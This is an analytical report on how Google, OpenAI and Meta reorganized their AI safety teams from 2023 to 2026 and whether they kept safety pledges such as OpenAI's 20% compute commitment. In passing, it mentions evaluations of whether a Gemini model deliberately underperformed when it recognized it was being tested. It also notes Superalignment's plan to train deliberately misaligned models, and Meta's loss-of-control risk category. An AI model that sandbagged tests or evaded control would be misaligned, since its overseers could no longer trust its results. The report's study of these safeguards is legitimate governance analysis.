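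The claim about accountability is weaker. In the same note, Pichai named the executives in charge of research, devices and Android, but nobody in charge of responsibility. He also did not explain who would answer for faults that can come from the model's training, from the instructions that the product adds to a user's request, or from both. One example is the historically inaccurate pictures of people that had recently led Google to pause the image feature of Gemini, its main family of models, as Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* recounted.

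Google paused the image feature in February, only weeks after the reviewers moved in January. Much of the development must have come before the move, so it would be wrong to blame the transfer for the image failure.

Pichai's note was mainly about speed. He opened it by promising to "simplify decisions and help us work better and faster". According to Google's *The AI opportunity*, the company also moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind later that year to improve feedback and "enable fast deployment" of new models. Within months of the Responsible AI researchers' arrival, the research lab was also running a consumer product.

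### The February 2025 rewrite of the AI Principles

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google organized the new version around bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Its central test is that Google should pursue AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The 2018 version included a similar test but also listed specific exclusions. An outsider can check whether a company has built a weapon much more easily than whether it has weighed benefits against risks correctly.

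Richardson wrote in the foreword that Google made the change because AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used every day, and because governments, standards bodies and other companies had developed their own frameworks since 2018. Google had also said in the old principles that the list of excluded uses "may evolve". It therefore rewrote this commitment openly rather than breaking it.

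The Responsible Innovation team had done more than anyone to make the surveillance rule usable. In 2022 it piloted a method in which reviewers examined what a system was for, then who would use it, then which safeguards could limit the harm. Google consulted its human rights staff and an outside group, Business for Social Responsibility, on the norms behind the method. Google removed the rule thirteen months after the team lost its leader and most of its staff.

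There is little evidence connecting the two events. The team applied the principles, but Google's descriptions of its work gave it no veto over their wording. No public account of the rewrite establishes whether Gennai would have objected more effectively than her successors or whether senior management would have overruled her.

Military demand is a better-supported explanation, though the evidence for it comes from later. Nolan reported that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. These companies had very different histories of reorganizing their safety staff, so reorganization probably doesn't explain why they all signed. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk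 and ordering the military to stop using its products, which gives some idea of what could happen to a company that refused.

More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June. He wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the contract and had largely ignored his warnings. He considered its limits even weaker than OpenAI's. Turner is a critic explaining his own resignation, but his account matches the general finding about ethics staff who rely on persuasion. He had expertise and access to colleagues as senior as Dean, but no formal role in the decision.

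The deal also exposed a gap that the merger had left around DeepMind's weapons pledge. Once Google dropped its own rule, no company policy matched the pledge, and DeepMind did not control the contract. The deal permits the use of Gemini for any lawful purpose, but there is no record of its use in an autonomous weapon, so the gap does not prove that the pledge was broken.

Five years after DeepMind's managers sought a separate company, some of its London staff sought a different legal protection, the right to bargain with the existing one. They launched a bid for union recognition in May 2026, and Nolan traces the campaign back to the rewrite. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service.

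### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the same February 2025 report that described the new principles, Google wrote that it published model cards for its most capable models. The next month it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google labeled that version experimental, although the public could already use it, and published a short model card in April.

Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, August 2025). PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, published the letter.

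Google kept its White House promise to report on significant new models, but it did so late, so it fell short more in timing than in substance. It had a partial defense, because the promise set no publication date and a company may reasonably treat a trial version differently from a finished product. But a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and the promise loses much of its value if a company can delay the report by calling a model "experimental" while the public uses it.

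The reorganizations explain little of the delay. Google had not dissolved any team responsible for the reports in the months before the release. The Responsible AI researchers had spent almost a year at DeepMind, where Pichai said their work would be most effective. The merger had not stopped Google from publishing promptly either. When the company introduced the first Gemini models in December 2023, eight months after the merger, it could already refer readers of that year's principles update to a technical paper detailing its safety testing.

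The early 2024 moves came after the paper that was published promptly and before the model card that was published late, so they might have contributed to the delay. That is a guess, but Google's haste is well documented. Pichai justified the merger and the 2024 changes largely as ways to move faster, and one DeepMind engineer told Nolan in 2026 that the company had been preoccupied the previous year with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI on chat. Competitive pressure explains both why Google released a model before its documentation and why it reorganized.

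Another engineer, speaking anonymously, made a similar connection, telling Nolan that when something at Google is badly underperforming, "their solution is to just do a huge reorg". The engineer was discussing the lab's commercial troubles, not safety reports. But if the description is accurate, a reorganization at Google is often a sign that the company is already behind, which leaves staff less time for work other than catching up.

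### Google's record up to late 2026

Google met the main Seoul deadline, with its Frontier Safety Framework in place and already updated by February 2025. The framework came from Google DeepMind, so the merged lab clearly shared ownership of it.

Google DeepMind changed again in 2026. Gemini 3 briefly led its rivals in late 2025, but Google then fell behind Anthropic and OpenAI. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that at an April meeting with hundreds of employees, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the lab to move faster. By August, Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because internal tests showed that it still lagged behind competitors.

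On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chairman and Kavukcuoglu would run the lab. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. Three engineers told Nolan that this moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied it and promised that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The 2021 talks left DeepMind with no legal means of enforcing such a promise, so keeping it depends on Google's goodwill.

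Within a month, in early September, Google moved about 90 safety staff in an "AI responsibility" team from Google DeepMind to global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganization. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Members feared that they would lose independence and access to Gemini's developers, and so would no longer know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

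Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products. This explanation is plausible, since the former Responsible Innovation staff had moved to global affairs in 2024. But Pichai told employees in April 2024 that researchers were being moved to bring them closer to the models, which is hard to reconcile with Google's later explanation.

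| Date | Who moved | New home | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation team | Office of Compliance and Integrity | More centralized governance |
| January 2024 | About 90% of the Responsible Innovation team | Trust and Safety, in global affairs | Its 2023 plan to spread the work across functions |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI researchers | Google DeepMind | Closer to where models are built |
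| September 2026 | AI responsibility team, about 90 people | Global affairs | Responsibility teams closer together |

Each reason is defensible by itself. Taken in order, they give a reviewer at Google little ground for expecting any arrangement to last.

Google's next major safety report was not obviously delayed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to its new model on 13 October 2026, and the full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), is dated the same month. The report assesses the model against the Frontier Safety Framework and has a section on testing by independent outsiders. About ten pages cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including whether the model recognized that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed.

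This report was not late, even though about six weeks earlier Google had moved a team that tested for those same dangers. That suggests reorganization is not the main cause of late reports. Competitive pressure was also at least as strong as in spring 2025, so pressure alone does not predict a late report either. The lawmakers' complaint may have made Google more careful, and the months of delay to its flagship may have given the testers more time.

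The Argon report is weak evidence about the September move, however, because much of the testing behind it probably took place while the team was still at DeepMind. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another frontier model on 28 October, 15 days after the Argon post, which again left little time for the move to have an effect. The staff feared that they would gradually lose touch with Gemini's developers, and any such effect would appear first in models whose development began after September 2026.

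## OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, 2023–2024

In July 2023, OpenAI made a promise that seemed to have both a number and a deadline, unlike most of the promises Meta and Google made. It pledged a fifth of its computing power for research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work. OpenAI broke up that team after about ten months. In October 2024 it also broke up AGI Readiness, a group that advised its leaders on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

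### The pledge of July 2023

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to supervise a model and judge its answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Sutskever and Leike thought systems far more intelligent than people could arrive within the decade, and that people would not be able to supervise them reliably.

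The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To train it, the team would use other AI models to help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone. It would then search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned to check that its methods caught them. All of this involves training and running many models, so a team short of chips could not do much of it.

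OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute here means time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", though news reports have usually described it as a promise to the Superalignment team. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so under this wording it could also count chips those teams used on the problem toward the promise.

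### What the pledge left open

OpenAI did not give the total amount of compute from which it would take the 20%. "Secured to date" might mean only the chips it was using in July 2023, or it might include chips it had ordered but not received. Publications also described the time frame differently. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute that OpenAI would secure over the next four years, which would be a much larger amount if the company kept buying chips. Lawfare later described it as 20% of the company's computing resources, with no date.

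It is also unclear whether OpenAI was promising ongoing use of a fifth of its chips or a fixed total of chip time. Suppose a company had 10,000 chips in July 2023. Under the first reading, it would reserve 2,000 of them for alignment research for four years. Under the second, it would first have to decide how many hours of chip time it had "secured", which could be a year's use of the 10,000 chips or their whole working life. It would then have to provide a fifth of those hours by the end of the fourth year, at any pace.

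The pace at which the team would receive computing power was also a problem inside OpenAI. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team who said nobody had told it whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute, equal to 20% of its July 2023 total, and meant to spread it evenly over 48 months. That is 5% of the total a year, or about 0.42% a month. OpenAI dissolved the team after roughly ten months, by which time alignment research should have received about 4%. The table shows the same calculation for each schedule that Kahn's source mentioned, with every figure as a share of the July 2023 total.

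| Schedule | Due after ten months | Due after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | About 17% | 80% |
| 5% each year | About 4% | 20% |
| 1% or 2% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 0.8% to 1.7% | 20% |

The 80% in the top row is hard to reconcile with a pledge of 20%, unless OpenAI meant a flow. Under the schedule in the bottom row, the most favorable to OpenAI, the company could have given the team very little by May 2024 and still have been on time, with 14% to 17% left for the final year. Waiting would also have made the pledge easier to keep, because the July 2023 total is fixed and AI companies have bought far more chips since.

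### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 compute total. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter. Between budget rounds, researchers could request additional "flex" compute for new projects, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

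The team still produced research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the compute shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. A team member said in a report carried by OODA Loop that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may have been one of Kahn's sources.

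An even schedule would have given the team only about 4% by May 2024, so receiving nothing close to 20% by then did not necessarily mean it was behind. The refusals are better evidence of a shortfall, because executives with a schedule in mind could have told the team when its share would arrive, and according to Kahn's source they never did.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and could take back their shares if they did. Altman said he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The sources therefore had good reason to stay anonymous, but readers cannot judge what grievances they may have had.

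According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation published two years later by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that the team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Farrow and Marantz discussed the investigation with Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026).

If the 1% to 2% is a share of the July 2023 total, the team received between a quarter and a half of what an even schedule required. But Tech Brew did not say what total the percentage referred to, and it may have been the compute that OpenAI was using at the time. If OpenAI used twice as much compute during those ten months as it had secured by July 2023, the team received the equivalent of 2% to 4% of the July 2023 total and may have been close to an even schedule. If OpenAI used only half as much as it had secured, the team received 0.5% to 1%. Older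 chips also do less work in an hour, so if the New Yorker's sources were counting chips, the team's share of the actual computing was smaller than the percentage suggests.

According to Tech Brew, Altman told the magazine that much of traditional AI safety did not fit his "vibes", but that OpenAI would keep running "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Neither remark is evidence of how much compute the team received.

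Together, these accounts make it likely that OpenAI gave the team less than an even share, though nobody outside the company can say how much less. They do not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as worded, because its four-year period runs until July 2027.

### How the team ended

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him and gave him the news. The staff rebelled, OpenAI rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board. Some reports said that Sutskever kept leading Superalignment remotely, but Kahn's sources said that he never returned to work and had no part in directing the team after that month.

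They also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to secure its compute. Five of them thought that the shortage worsened after November. Another objected that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both may be right, since an existing shortage can get worse. If the five are right, the team lost its influence with top management about six months before OpenAI dissolved it, while it still had its name, its staff and its other leader.

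Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May and explained why two days later, the day news of the dissolution came out, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also told OpenAI's remaining employees that he was counting on them to change the culture.

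Leike's posts are the most important evidence because he posted them under his own name. He had run the team, knew what it had asked for and had helped to write the pledge. But he did not give a percentage, and his complaint that the team was "sometimes" struggling for compute was milder than those of Kahn's anonymous sources.

Sutskever gave a different reason for leaving, saying under oath in October 2025 that he had "a big new vision", as CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reported. Fortune (2024) covered the new company he announced a month after leaving. His resignation is therefore poor evidence of a protest about compute. He did value the team highly, and testified in May 2026 that it had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

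He gave this testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, who accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Musk's accusation was separate from the compute pledge, so the outcome does not settle whether OpenAI kept it.

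After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other posts. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research efforts.

The executives had been refusing the team compute for months before the dissolution, so the dissolution cannot have caused the reported shortfall. The refusals may instead have contributed to the dissolution, since the OODA Loop report lists them among the reasons several team members resigned that week, and OpenAI closed the team once both of its leaders had gone. The shortage and the closure may also have both resulted from the priorities that Leike had been arguing against.

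### What the dissolution changed

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on X. They thanked him, agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work, and described an approach based on "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus on testing the models it was developing and do less theoretical work on making future ones safe.

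Holmes defended the approach two weeks later in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. The argument is that researchers can test a safety method on a model that exists, while ideas about controlling a superintelligence may turn out to be irrelevant to the systems companies build. The history of the field only partly supports this argument. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, points out that researchers concerned with future AGI devised some of the most effective ways of controlling current models, such as stopping them from writing malware. A company that asks those researchers to work only on its next product might get fewer such methods later. Superalignment had also planned to do much of its work by experimenting on existing models.

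OpenAI offered the team's remaining staff other posts, and some moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, according to Goldman. Alignment research at the company did not stop in May 2024, and under the wording of the pledge, the compute those researchers used elsewhere could still count toward the 20%. Lawfare's preferred explanation for the closure, that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, therefore goes further than the evidence.

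But the two people who wrote the pledge had left, and so had the only team whose compute anyone could easily compare with the promised share. To check the pledge after May 2024, someone at OpenAI would have had to go through every research team's projects, decide which ones were about aligning superintelligence and add up the chips they used. Neither Kahn nor Goldman named anyone who had taken on this job. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee the same month to make recommendations on "critical safety and security decisions", but its announced task did not include dividing up compute.

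OpenAI's pledge to use a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 for alignment research is still on its website. The company has grown so much that it may already have used more than that, which would fulfill the pledge as written. But it never published the total or a running count of the compute used, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the pledge or forgot it.

### The loss of safety researchers in 2024

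In August 2024 Goldman reported that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within a few months. The figure came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, who estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained.

This was one person's estimate, made four months after he resigned in April. Goldman did not explain whom the estimate included. The Superalignment team still had about 25 members in May, after its leaders left. They would account for most of his 30, even though people elsewhere at OpenAI also worked on AGI. He may have used a narrow definition of safety work or been thinking of a different date.

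Kokotajlo's estimate of 14 departures has some support. Goldman named eight people who had left, including John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder. Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo himself bring the total to eleven, so most of the 14 can be identified if Kokotajlo counted all of them. Kahn had reported in May that at least six safety researchers from various teams had left in addition to Superalignment's two leaders, so a good part of the loss came before the dissolution.

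Kokotajlo told Goldman he thought the departures were "just people sort of individually giving up." He suspected that many of those who left shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready to handle it. He also complained that people who wanted to publish research on the risks faced a "chilling effect." He had become worried before Altman's dismissal, but he thought there was no turning back once three board members concerned with AGI safety had left.

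OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that the risks needed rigorous debate. In the statement Goldman quoted, it did not dispute the number. Well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li think that the danger to humanity is exaggerated and that AGI is decades away. If they are right, the departures mattered less. Their view does not affect the pledge, though, because OpenAI made it assuming that superintelligence might arrive within the decade.

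As other reporters repeated the estimate, it came to cover more people than Kokotajlo had meant. By October, Fortune (2024) was writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had departed. Kokotajlo had counted only people working on AGI, not those working on the safety of OpenAI's current products.

### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was breaking up his team. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* describes two kinds of readiness: whether OpenAI could manage increasingly powerful AI, and whether the rest of the world could, including by regulating companies like OpenAI. Brundage had advised the company's executives and board on both. He judged that neither the world nor any leading AI company was ready for AGI, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

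Brundage gave three reasons for leaving. He lacked time for research he considered important, and OpenAI's restrictions on what he could publish had become too much for him, although he thought it reasonable for a company to have some. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, when he commented on AI policy. Finally, he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do.

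None of these is an accusation that OpenAI had broken a promise. Brundage encouraged people to work there and praised the company's growing investment in safety culture. His account is more favorable than Leike's, and it deserves weight because he was about to become independent and had just said he wanted to speak more freely. However, the post was also a farewell to colleagues with whom he hoped to publish a paper.

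Brundage said the economic research group under Pamela Mishkin would move together to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members would join various teams, and he was helping to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Josh Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* later reported that OpenAI had dissolved that team too.

Rosie Campbell, a member of AGI Readiness, gave a less favorable account when she testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. She said the team had studied the risks of AGI and was particularly concerned that a few companies might come to control most of the capability, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI let the members look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none in which she could continue the work she wanted to do, and she left. She said about half her team left OpenAI. She thought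 it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work being done".

Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. The Mendocino Voice, reporting on her testimony, dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024, about half a year too late. Her account of her decision to leave is more reliable, because it matches what she told colleagues at the time. In her message to them, she listed her subjects as tests for dangerous capabilities, the possible sentience of AI systems, and the control of AI agents that act on their own, and wrote that she could not see a place to continue that kind of work at OpenAI. So although each team member could take a new post, some of the old subjects may have had nobody to pursue them.

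There is little sign that a safety commitment depended on AGI Readiness in October 2024. Brundage's teams had earlier started OpenAI's program for outside experts to red-team its models and led the work on its first several safety reports. The White House commitments later covered both. But he described these as work his teams had begun, and by 2024 OpenAI had a separate team, Preparedness, to test new models for severe risks. By then, AGI Readiness mainly did research and advised OpenAI's leaders, and the company had not publicly promised to keep seeking its advice or to follow it.

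## Meta Superintelligence Labs and Meta's safety framework, 2025–2026

Meta restructured its AI work four times between May 2025 and March 2026. In April 2026 it made two executive posts responsible for its safety framework, a job it had previously given to an unnamed "leadership team". This may be a counterexample to the view that frequent reorganization makes it harder for a company to keep its promises, because responsibility for the framework became clearer after the restructurings.

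### The reorganizations of 2025 and 2026

| Date | What Meta did | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Split its AI work into a products team and a group called AGI Foundations | Connor Hayes (products); Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel (AGI Foundations) |
| 30 June 2025 | Put its AI businesses and projects under a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer |
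| 19 August 2025 | Divided the lab into four teams | Wang |
| March 2026 | Created an applied AI engineering unit outside the lab | Maher Saba, reporting to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer |
| Reported August 2026 | Abandoned a restructuring plan that would have laid off thousands of people | Not applicable |

Axios reported that no one lost their job in the May 2025 split and that Meta hoped smaller groups would develop products faster. The arrangement lasted about a month. Users had responded poorly to Meta's Llama 4 models that April, and Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild the team. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI, and hired its chief executive, Wang. Fortune (2025) described the new lab as an umbrella for all of Meta's AI work.

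Bosworth had broken up a central AI organization in 2022 so that product groups would own their AI. Three years later, Zuckerberg reversed this by putting the work back under one executive. That August, Meta divided the labs into teams, giving Wang direct control of TBD Lab, which develops the language models, and leaving long-term research to FAIR under Rob Fergus, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Part of the work then went back to Bosworth through Saba's unit. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang.

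Meta was also trying to reorganize its wider workforce around AI agents. In June, *Meta’s top AI product executive is leaving the company* (The News International, 2026) reported that Emily Dalton Smith, the head of product for this "AI for Work" program, was leaving months after her appointment. In August, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that Meta had dropped the larger plan because the AI was not good enough.

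Meta said it made these changes to get faster products and better models. The changes mainly affected safety work by putting it under new management. Meta had dispersed its Responsible AI team in 2023, but by spring 2026 it had safety staff inside its main AI lab. The lab's safety reports credit one team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. MATS's profile *Felix Binder* describes a researcher's work on the lab's alignment team to shape a model's values early in training. In May 2026 Meta was still recruiting, and its advertisement *Program Manager, MSL Safety & Preparedness* (2026) sought someone to build and manage safety frameworks.

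### The framework promised at Seoul

Meta met the Seoul deadline by publishing its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, in time for the summit in France. It presented the framework as following from the commitments it had signed the previous May. The framework covered catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. For each danger, Meta worked out threat scenarios, or sequences of events that could lead to a catastrophe, and promised to test how much a model would help someone carry one out.

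The result put a model at one of three levels. Meta could release a model at the moderate level. A model was at the high level if it gave significant help but did not make a whole scenario possible. Meta would hold it back until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. A model was at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not remove the risk. Meta would stop developing such a model until it had identified adequate safeguards.

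Research or product teams reviewed the risk that remained after safeguards, with support from other disciplines where necessary, and the leadership team then approved the model or asked for more work. Meta also left it to "senior-level decision-makers", again unnamed, to make the final judgment of how much help a model gave.

Meta changed the management of its AI twice within five months. It had not publicly identified who was responsible for the commitment, so outsiders could not tell whether the people who approved models in February still did so in July, or who had replaced them. This is not evidence that Meta skipped a review.

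### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier document in April 2026.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets a model's risk level | Unnamed senior decision-makers | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Who approves its release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the director in one passage; the Chief AI Officer in another |
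| Main test for dangerous models | Whether the model would uniquely enable a threat scenario | Whether it could substantially contribute to one |
| What happens at the critical level | Development stops until Meta identifies adequate safeguards | Development continues only if Meta has put safeguards in place and checked that they work |
| Which models it covers | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's own earlier models or the most advanced ones, and any trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations |
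| What Meta publishes | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

Meta also added a third danger, loss of control, in which people permanently lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system.

At the critical level, Meta replaced the label "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". This is the change most likely to worry a critic, but the substance changed less than the labels suggest. Meta could previously resume work once it had identified adequate safeguards, and now it must also have implemented and validated them. The new test also covers more models, since a model can contribute substantially to an attack without being essential to it. However, Meta gave up an explicit pause while it investigated, and it now has to judge whether catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which leaves more to the decision-makers' discretion.

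The Seoul text requires a public explanation of such changes. Meta attached a log that lists the new labels but gives few reasons for the changes. Meta's 8 April announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the new version "more rigorous" and did not mention that Meta had removed the word "Stop".

Under Meta's new definition, a model can count as frontier because it is more capable than Meta's own previous models. Without this rule, a company that had fallen behind its rivals could argue that its newest model needed no review because it did not match the most advanced ones. Meta was in roughly that position in April 2026. Its new model, Muse Spark, solved 65% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%.

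### The director and the chief AI officer

The director is responsible for assessing risks, implementing safeguards, publishing the preparedness reports, updating the framework and reporting on the risks of models that Meta uses internally. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and must make sure the director has enough people, money and computing power to do "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". This closely follows the wording on roles and resources in the Seoul commitments.

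Written duties have an advantage over a team's customs because a new director inherits a list of tasks, and Meta cannot easily claim that nobody knew about a report it had promised. A director who is short of computing power can also cite the duty to provide resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team could cite a figure of 20%, but apparently had no schedule for receiving the computing power. Meta's director has no figure, so the director and the executive who controls the resources will have to argue over whether they are "sufficient".

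That executive, Alexandr Wang, also builds the models. His official Meta biography, *Alexandr Wang*, says that he leads Meta Superintelligence Labs and drives its projects "from concept to execution". He therefore has to approve or delay the release of his own lab's work. He is under considerable pressure. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts Wang's story that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, took him aside several times in late 2025 to say that "this model has to work". Meta expects to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly double the previous year's total.

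The director's authority is unclear from the framework. Meta wrote in its description of the release decision that the Chief AI Officer "or" the director will decide whether to approve a model or require more work, but it wrote in the section on accountability that deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Neither passage gives the director a veto over a launch that Wang wants. A director who objects can record a high risk level, ask for more tests and argue, but the framework does not set out what happens if Wang disagrees.

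The case for giving both jobs to one person is that Wang can move staff and computing power to safety work without negotiating with another department, and he cannot blame a committee if a release goes wrong. But an executive who weighs a launch against its risks needs someone who can challenge the decision.

Meta has reviewers outside the lab. Under the framework's "lines of defense" model, an internal governance function periodically reviews the company's risk management, and the board oversees compliance. Meta did not give either the power to block a particular model, and it did not say whether the governance function reports directly to the board, as an independent audit unit would.

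Every new launch at Meta must also pass a company-wide risk review, which has to show that risks are sufficiently mitigated and safeguards are in place. Meta did not specify how much of this review people must do, so it could replace human reviewers with automated checks and still satisfy the framework's wording.

Employees can report a breach of the framework confidentially or anonymously, under a procedure that Meta was still developing in April. All reports eventually go to the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director. Wang would therefore receive any complaint that he approved a model too early, although Meta promises employees protection from retaliation.

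### Who holds the director's post

The framework names the post but not the person who holds it. In April 2026 that was most likely Summer Yue, whom Meta listed as the contact for its safety report on Muse Spark. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* describes her as a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs and a former director of safety and standards at Scale AI. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* refers to the lab's "director of safety and alignment", a title similar but not identical to the one in the framework.

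Yue, if she does hold the post, came from the company that Wang founded and ran. A long working relationship could make it easier for her to bring him bad news, or harder for her to oppose him in front of others.

Meta's next major safety report, in July, listed Nathaniel Li as its contact. That does not show that Meta replaced the director, because a company may list any of a report's authors as its contact. Naming the director in each report would take Meta almost no effort and would let outsiders see when someone new takes the post.

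### The Muse Spark report

Meta put Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's lab, into its AI assistant on 8 April 2026, the day it announced the new framework. Meta had let anyone download its earlier models, and in 2025 it had argued that this allowed outsiders to assess them independently. It kept Muse Spark largely to its own products, so outsiders had to rely more on what Meta published to assess it.

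On launch day Meta announced its safety report and described its contents, and a technical blog post gave some of the main results. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April. Unless that is the date of a revision, people used the model for almost three weeks before they could read the full evidence for its safety. The framework requires a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" but doesn't specify a number of days, so the delay is at most a mild shortfall, similar to Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

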